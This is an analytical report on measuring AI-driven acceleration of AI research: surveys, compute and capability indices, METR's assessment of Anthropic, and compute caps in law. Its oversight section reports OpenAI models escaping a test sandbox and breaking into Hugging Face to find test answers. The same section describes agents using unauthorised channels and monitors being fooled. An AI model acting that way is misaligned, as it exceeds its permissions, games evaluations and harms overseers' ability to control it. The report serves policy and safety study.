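Surveys are much cheaper and mostly err in the opposite direction. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median answers were that they worked 3 times as fast with AI but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

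Researchers can honestly report that AI increases their speed much more than the value of their work. A researcher who spends an hour with AI on a dashboard that would have taken two days by hand has worked sixteen times faster, but if the dashboard was never worth two days, the project has gained much less than that. People who have AI take on more of these quick, less important tasks. Their answers about speed include the full time saved on them, although how much research accelerates depends on the value of the work.

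People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. Seven respondents to the 2026 survey claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample was also not random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

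Companies have nevertheless used surveys as evidence of safety. Anthropic cited one in February 2026 to support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, but found that the survey provided little evidence for it because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

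The largest gap between perception and measurement so far comes from the same company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported on METR's later investigation of Anthropic, in which staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while its benchmark scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Some of this gap may be real, since researchers who each work much faster still have to share the same chips. METR recommends asking managers about the value their teams produce and surveying the same people repeatedly. With repeated surveys, a constant bias would matter less because changes between surveys would still be informative.

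### Records of how the work gets done

Records that a company keeps anyway avoid some of these biases. Chan and colleagues suggest software that classifies what is on researchers' screens and reports the share of time spent on each activity. If researchers move from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and reviewing its output, automation is under way. The software would miss thinking done away from the desk, and it can't distinguish careful review from cursory review. A change in company priorities could also shift the figures, and staff may object to the surveillance. The main advantage of this method is that it also records time spent on review, so it measures oversight as well as automation.

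Compute gives an earlier signal, since agents start using chips as soon as they take on work. A company would label each job on its clusters as training, experiments, internal use of models or service to customers. Internal use could grow just because the company is growing, so Chan and colleagues compare it with service to customers. OpenAI has reported a similar measure, a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to its coding agents. More efficient models would lower the figure even if automation had not fallen, and a company could change it by relabelling jobs. Companies also define the categories differently, so comparisons between them may mean little.

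The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. Any company can calculate it from its accounts, but on its own it is a poor indicator. A company that spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and other costs has a capital share of 75%. If it doubles its compute to train a bigger model, the share rises to 86%, even if people do the same work as before. If the price of chips halves instead, the share falls to 60%, even if AI is taking over more of the research.

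Reading the capital share alongside the distribution of compute removes much of this ambiguity. A rise in the capital share is weak evidence of automation if the new compute goes to a training run. But if the compute goes to internal agents while spending on staff stays flat, the company is probably buying chips to do work that researchers would otherwise do.

Headcount is likely to be the last indicator to change. Human labour can become more valuable while people still do the one part of the job that AI can't, so a company may keep hiring until shortly before full automation. Toner and colleagues add that companies could sideline researchers well before they stop employing them.

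Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all of the research while progress is still limited by one human activity, such as choosing the direction. Automating that activity could then speed up progress dramatically but barely change the other metrics. This is the reason to watch AI's role in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to launch a large training run and how to divide compute between teams. A company could add a short questionnaire to its approval process for major decisions. The people signing off would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, and who checked the AI's contribution.

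The questionnaire answers would be subjective, and researchers may not want to admit how much a model decided for them. A company could check the answers against the model's logs, which would show whether the model made its recommendation before or after the researchers decided.

Companies own nearly all of these records, and outsiders who get access may not be able to publish everything they find. METR had about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026, but Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about the acceleration of its AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One of Anthropic's founders defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, but those details would also let outsiders check METR's conclusion.

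### Measuring the pace itself

The Epoch Capabilities Index lets researchers follow progress after individual benchmarks become too easy. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability (*C*) equals a benchmark's difficulty (*D*) should score 50%, and a third parameter (*s*) sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit the scores of many models. Models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one make it possible to place the two on the same scale. Epoch AI fixes the units of that scale by assigning set values to two reference models. It then plots *C* against release date and fits a line, whose slope is the pace of progress in points per year.

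The index still needs new benchmarks, because models far above a benchmark's difficulty get nearly the same score. With a slope of 0.1, a model 40 points above the difficulty should score 98.2%, and a model 50 points above it 99.3%. A few faulty questions would hide that difference. If the strongest models score this high on most benchmarks, their estimates depend on the few that remain hard.

Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes internal benchmarks, so its values are not comparable with the public ones. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses a chart on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview about 161 in April. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. To estimate how much the pace had changed, Anthropic fitted one straight line before a break point and another after it. Growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8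 points a year, with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold with the break one model later. An analyst who chooses the break point after seeing the data can therefore report either a moderate acceleration or a huge one, so the period used for a threshold should be specified in advance.

A single jump may not be an acceleration, because a company can switch to a much larger model once and then return to the old pace. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. He considered a one-time jump in size one of the more plausible explanations but couldn't rule out a feedback loop.

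Outsiders who rely on public scores will also see an acceleration months after the company could have, because they have to wait for each model's release. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single step up at Mythos and no other change in pace. That reading no longer holds once the company's unreleased models are included.

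The growth exponent depended on the choice of scale, and the index has the same underlying problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. This objection is serious for a threshold on pace, such as "twice as many points a year". It matters much less for a threshold on level, because a rule that requires action at 170 points only needs the index to rank models correctly.

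Compute efficiency, which Chan and colleagues also include, has more natural units, but it depends on the size of the training run. They cite a comparison in which the transformer, the network design behind today's models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Measured efficiency could therefore rise because companies bought more chips, even if AI researchers contributed nothing. The metric also gives late warning, because a new capability doesn't affect it until a second model matches that capability with less compute.

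### Oversight and the July 2026 incident

The most direct way to measure oversight is to stage an attack, in which testers act as a misbehaving AI system and count how often the company's monitoring catches them. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent several weeks doing this inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately. The result is informative about the monitors, but it doesn't show how often a model would try to evade them.

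A company could track ordinary mistakes by counting defects. It would take random samples of AI-written code and analyses, record how closely a person had reviewed each one, and note any faults found later. Chan and colleagues would also track how much the company uses AI in high-stakes decisions. More defects in minor scripts are a nuisance, and more AI involvement in decisions may be justified if the AI has become more reliable. If both measures rise together, the company is relying more heavily on work that is getting worse.

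Defect counts should also be reported with the time spent on review. If reviewers find 50 defects in January and 30 in June, but spend half as much time looking in June, the work has probably become worse, because at January's hourly rate they would have found only 25. Written permissions, which list what AI may do without approval, should likewise be compared with what happens in practice, because approval can become a formality.

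Subversion incidents come from real work, which makes them more convincing than tests. A company would record what the AI system did, how people noticed and how much harm it could have caused. METR also rates each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permissions and how much it tried to hide this. A simple count would miss a rise in deception if the number of incidents stayed the same, and the number recorded depends above all on how well the company looks for them.

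In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to search for the answers to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, and that Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible. According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face's team had already detected and stopped the activity when the two companies made contact.

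OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later, but it had missed earlier signs. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, more than seven weeks before the alarm. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. If OpenAI had honestly counted its known incidents on July 17, it would have left out its most serious incident.

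Better monitoring might have prevented the attack. OpenAI used software to monitor its models' reasoning in most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also later found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The frequency of these messages could have served as an early-warning indicator, but nobody was tracking it.

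The case also shows why a low or falling count is hard to interpret. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour. By then, other agents at OpenAI had been communicating through unauthorised channels for weeks. METR itself had warned that a sharp drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean that they had learned to evade detection. As the victim, Hugging Face had its own reason to investigate, but if an AI system quietly sabotaged an experiment inside a company, there might be no outsider to notice.

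### Why experts can read the same data differently

Better measurement may not settle where AI research is heading. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. In one model, the feedback loop leads to an explosion. In another, it fizzles out. In a third, the tasks that haven't been automated limit overall progress, as Amdahl's law predicts. In the fourth, which they call the "expanding pie", people keep discovering new kinds of work that progress requires and that AI can't yet do.

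People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence that seems to favour the other side. When the workshop met, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. The slow-progress side took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast-progress side blamed poor software tools, which they expected developers to fix soon. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It could be the start of a feedback loop, or AI could be working through the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and progress could stall after that.

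Some combinations of indicators would still separate these models. If people keep taking on new kinds of research work as AI takes over the old kinds, that supports the expanding-pie model. If the same few human tasks remain for years and hold up progress, Amdahl's law is the better description. An explosion and a fizzle are harder to tell apart, because automation rises in both and only the pace of progress differs. As the earlier growth example showed, that difference may become clear only when much of the time to react has passed.

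## What do the indicators show now, and would the warning come in time?

AI progress has probably sped up at one leading developer, and AI itself is probably the main reason. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to METR's list, which Zvi quotes, they saw, among other things, benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient training had become. Anthropic withheld a few items it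 considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason.

### Twice the old pace

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a comparison by METR in which the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two.

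Based on everything they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it allows for the chance that the index measures the wrong thing or that Anthropic's earlier pace was unusual, as well as for noise in the scores.

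The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

Unreleased models may also explain part of the gap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of these models, whose training finished between July and October. METR investigated only Anthropic, so it probably had no equally recent models from the other companies.

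### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the faster progress. Compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributed to the earlier pace, so it could explain the change only if its growth had sped up.

That leaves help from AI and other causes, such as new ideas from human researchers. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One simple reading is that AI contributes 80% of the extra pace. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times its old pace without it. AI would then be making the company about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is well under double.

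AI's share was probably smaller at the start. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic gave a similar account in April 2026, when its Mythos Preview model scored far above the previous trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as attributing the gains it could identify to human research, after interviews with the people involved. Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

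Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains from AI. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of its strongest internal model reported a twelvefold increase in productivity, double what staff had reported for an earlier model a few months before. According to Infobae, METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

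Other estimates suggest how large that difference is. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up of labour would make progress 1.75 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) guesses that the pace of research would double if each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive. If each relationship followed a power law, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make progress about 2.7 to 4 times as fast, and a gain of about three to five times would be enough to produce the measured 1.9. On these assumptions, Anthropic's staff overrate their gains by a factor of two to four.

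Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise in merged code implies coding agents have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. He names several ways this could be wrong. For example, AI might write more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, or most of the extra code might have so little value that nobody would have written it before.

### What readers can't check

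METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, according to Zvi, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can follow the measurement based on the index, but because of the redactions they can't fully retrace the 80% share or judge for themselves whether chips, data or ideas will soon hold progress back.

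METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. It adds, in the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Publishing everything might therefore have increased disagreement. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let a second group look at it.

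In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks. His agreement carries some weight because he can see the unredacted data, but a company about to sell shares can also benefit from appearing to progress quickly.

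Anthropic's earlier risk reports show why an outside estimate is useful. In its May 2026 review, METR judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR objected to the weak staff survey and said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that the report relied heavily on tests and internal monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

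Six months later, METR found a situation much like the one Anthropic had overlooked in its argument. Staff told METR's investigators that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant and made few fully autonomous contributions, but that the pace of research had still roughly doubled.

In its next risk report, in August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less sure of this rating than before because models had reached the top of the scale on its best task-based tests. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the overall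 speedup exceeded two. It also thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and KSL reports METR's overall finding that the public version understated the acceleration. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a threshold. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a company that reports only whether it is above or below the threshold can choose which to report.

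### Signs outside Anthropic

AI progress also sped up in 2024, for reasons that had little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April, and growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October. Both changes came around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and began to use more reinforcement learning.

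In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best, with a one-time jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration.

AI assistance probably did not cause the change in 2024. Even in early 2025, developers in a METR trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). So a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop, and something similar may have happened again in late 2025.

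Records of discoveries offer a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks or a company's permission. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public data on discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Algorithms matter most for runaway progress because better ones can go straight into the next model, whereas AI could find many more software flaws or prove many more theorems without bringing its successor any closer. Discoveries are also a late signal, since they can become public long after the models that made them possible.

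Company revenue has accelerated as well, but total revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd found that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company earns $9 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third.

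Less evidence is available for OpenAI and Google. OpenAI reports how much work its agents do, which measures activity rather than progress. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models is closer to what a regulator would need, but it doesn't distinguish between companies.

### Has the warning already come?

This indicator has changed while people are still in charge, as an early warning should. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. It found no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously limit progress over the next twelve months. Zvi writes that, by a naive extrapolation, full RSI may be less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation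 possible by the end of that year.

The acceleration also came sooner than many specialists expected. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 8%. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

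Sceptics can answer that the index covers mostly tasks whose results are easy to check. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because a program can score each attempt. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, likewise found the largest gains from reasoning models where answers are easy to verify. If AI is improving much more slowly at choosing research directions, a doubling on the index overstates how close AI is to running the research. METR is also less certain about progress on broader, less clearly defined tasks.

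METR acknowledges that the comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If the company's normal pace was 30% higher than the baseline, the acceleration would be about 1.5 rather than 1.9.

The length of task that Anthropic's models can complete doesn't fit either account very well. By Anthropic's figures, its best model could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. That length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. But the figures cover only three models, and more than half of the second year came before October 2025.

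Most of these objections would make the acceleration smaller or less general but would not eliminate it. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, or to evidence that the index sometimes understates growth in real-world effects.

But even a true doubling of the pace of progress, mostly due to AI, would not prove that a runaway had begun. In the growth equation, a one-time rise in *a* makes progress faster without changing the exponent, whereas a runaway requires the pace to keep rising as the models improve. If a second assessment in mid-2027 again found about twice the old pace, AI would look like a powerful tool with a limited effect. Finding three or four times the old pace would be much stronger evidence of a feedback loop, though by then there would be less time to respond.

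### Thirteen months of delay

The measured acceleration began in October 2025, and METR's estimate became public 13 months later. At 1.9 times the old pace, those 13 months brought as much progress as about 25 months would have before (20 to 36 months across the confidence interval).

About ten months of this delay passed before METR began its investigation at Anthropic. The investigation took eleven weeks, and METR published the results a week after finishing. Some waiting was unavoidable, because it takes several models to show that a slope has changed, but Anthropic's own chart already showed a steeper slope by April 2026. If AI contributed little to the change at first, the warning about a feedback loop came less than 13 months late, but METR's public estimates don't show when AI's contribution became large.

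New laws take longer. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, came into force about 12 months after its introduction in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act took 39 months, from April 2021 to August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The table shows what would happen if legislators had started work when METR published and the pace stayed at 1.9.

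| Event | Date | Months since October 2025 | Months of former progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steeper slope visible inside Anthropic | April 2026 | 6 | 11 |
| METR begins its investigation | August 2026 | 10 | 19 |
| METR publishes | November 2026 | 13 | 25 |
| A law as fast as California's takes effect | November 2027 | 25 | 48 |
| A law as slow as the EU's takes effect | February 2030 | 52 | 99 |

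If Todd's extrapolation is right, a law made on the Californian timetable would come a few weeks before AI research was close to fully automated, and one made on the European timetable would come more than two years after. Both calculations assume that a legislature would act on the first warning, even with most of the evidence redacted.

Governments can get information faster than they can pass laws. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, was annual at first, but Bengio and his co-authors found that one report a year could not keep up with AI progress and began to issue updates between editions. A regulator that already had the power to halt a training run could act on such an update within weeks, and a company with its own rule for halting one could act the same day.

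More regular measurement would also help. If METR had been able to publish in April 2026, governments would have had seven more months, equal to about 13 months of progress at the old pace. But the evidence would have been much weaker, because at that point there was only one surprising model, the slope depended heavily on where the analyst put the break, and the company credited its own researchers.

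## Where could a cap on computing power or capability be set?

If governments agree on a cap before warning signs appear, they don't have to spend a year or more passing a law afterwards. A cap forbids developers to go beyond a set level of computing power or capability. Laws in Europe and the United States already contain numerical thresholds, but these only trigger duties. A developer that crosses one has to notify a regulator, assess risks or publish documents, and may then continue.

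Both kinds of rule usually count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each step up in the exponent, such as from 10^25 to 10^26, means ten times as much computing.

### Thresholds now in law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the three main laws. *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society at large. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, which can happen while it is still planning the training run, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A developer can contest the classification, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the developer bears the burden of proof.

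The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluations. The Commission can also demand access to the models, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

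California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires these developers to publish a report with each new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default.

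New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a frontier model and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but once they file, the Act does not limit the size of the models they can train.

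The version that New York's legislature first passed came closer to a cap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model. The bill exempted use for developing or evaluating that model, but apparently not for building a different one, so it might have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model to build its successor. The final law has no such prohibition, and its definition of deployment covers only making a model available to others.

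Congress could still weaken both state laws. The proposed FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, although one of its sponsors now wants stricter state laws to stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that no federal statute had overridden state AI laws by late November.

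### Two proposals for a real cap

In *Taking control*, an early proposal written for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called for a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. Only a secure research body run jointly by many countries would be allowed to train anything larger. For models between the cap and a lower threshold, which they did not quantify, a developer would have to convince a regulator in advance that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. The EU's current threshold is ten times the proposed cap.

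The physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, set the cap a thousand times higher in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Its policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, would limit training to 10^27 FLOP to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. No developer had used that much compute for a model at the time, so the cap would have affected only future models. A second cap would limit an AI system's running speed to 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP per second in use.

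Aguirre roughly estimates that 10^18 FLOP per second takes about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, so the cap on running AI systems, 10^20 FLOP per second, corresponds to about 100,000 chips. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP in 116 days.

The cap on running matters for recursive self-improvement because research effort depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, and how fast. With a training cap alone, a company could run an existing model on every chip it owned. But the cap on running applies to each system, so a company with ten times the permitted compute might stay under the cap by dividing its agents into ten systems. A regulator would have to decide whether agents that contribute to the same codebase count as one system. Aguirre's definitions suggest they do, because the definitions include every computation that could have affected an output.

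### Why compute, and why it is only a proxy

Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, whereas advanced chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Aguirre points out that one company, ASML, builds the machines that etch AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes the vast majority of them. A government that wants to limit compute therefore has to deal with only a handful of firms.

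Compute is also known in advance, because a developer has to reserve chips long before a large run begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that the duty to notify the Commission should begin when the developer commits those resources. When California reviews its definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law applies to it, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A FLOP count meets all three criteria fairly well, while a test score isn't available until there is a model to test.

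The drawback of a compute cap is that it limits an input. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and produce models of very different ability, and the same model is more dangerous with access to a company's servers than without it. The most serious weakness is that the relationship between compute and capability changes every year.

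### How quickly a fixed cap erodes

Suppose algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year. After *t* years, a training run at a cap of *C* FLOP achieves what would have taken C·g^t FLOP when the cap was set. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator must lower the cap to C/g^t. The table applies this to a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

| Efficiency gain per year | What 10^26 FLOP is worth after three years | Cap needed to hold effective compute constant |
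|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10^27 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 8-fold | 5.1 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^23 |

The first row matches the long-run record. Aguirre cites a study in which the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year, and the 700-fold saving in matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026 implies about the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain for recent language models. A sixfold gain would mean that algorithms were improving about 1.6 times as fast as Cunningham and colleagues assume. If algorithmic progress had sped up by the 1.9 times that METR measured for Anthropic's models overall, the yearly gain would be about eightfold. The last row is speculative because METR's figure covers only one company and reflects more than algorithms, but a regulator who plans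 for a threefold gain may well be using an outdated rate.

Even in the threefold case, the cap after three years would have to be below the EU's current threshold for notifying the Commission. In the sixfold case, it would have to be below the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti and Wasil proposed.

Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. According to Aguirre, the cost of computing performance has fallen by about 30% a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, that decline could let a company match today's $100 million training run for about $1.3 million in three years. A regulator would then have to watch far more companies, and Aguirre concedes that the amount of hardware needed could become uncomfortably small.

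The calculation may overestimate how far the cap has to fall, because it assumes that new algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. Some, like the transformer, help much more in large runs. If recent algorithms are like this, lowering the cap 27-fold would push developers into smaller runs where those algorithms help less, and the most capable legal model would get worse.

The right level for a cap also depends on how often the regulator reviews it. If the regulator updates the cap once a year and algorithms improve threefold in that time, the cap allows three times the intended effective compute just before each update. To keep effective compute within the intended limit all year, the regulator has to set the cap at a third of that limit at each update, or at an eighth if algorithms improve eightfold.

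The thresholds in current law face pressure to rise. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the threshold is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, it has to rise as training runs grow. California's yearly review has the same aim.

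A cap meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach has to fall, because that ability takes less compute each year. The appropriate cap and reporting threshold therefore diverge, so a government that turned its reporting threshold into a cap could not serve both purposes with one number. California's legislature recognized part of this problem in the findings of SB 53, which say that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require further legislation.

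### Compute that the count can miss

A developer can also get more capability out of the same official total if the rules don't count some of the computing power used. The California and New York laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the original training run and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning is above their threshold of 10^26.

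The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model was trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the company could use almost 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it without reaching that threshold.

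These totals exclude the compute a model uses when it works on a task. Reasoning models often do better if they can work on a problem for longer, so the same model may pass a test with a lot of compute and fail it with less. A training cap can't limit the compute used this way, which is another reason for Aguirre's cap on running models.

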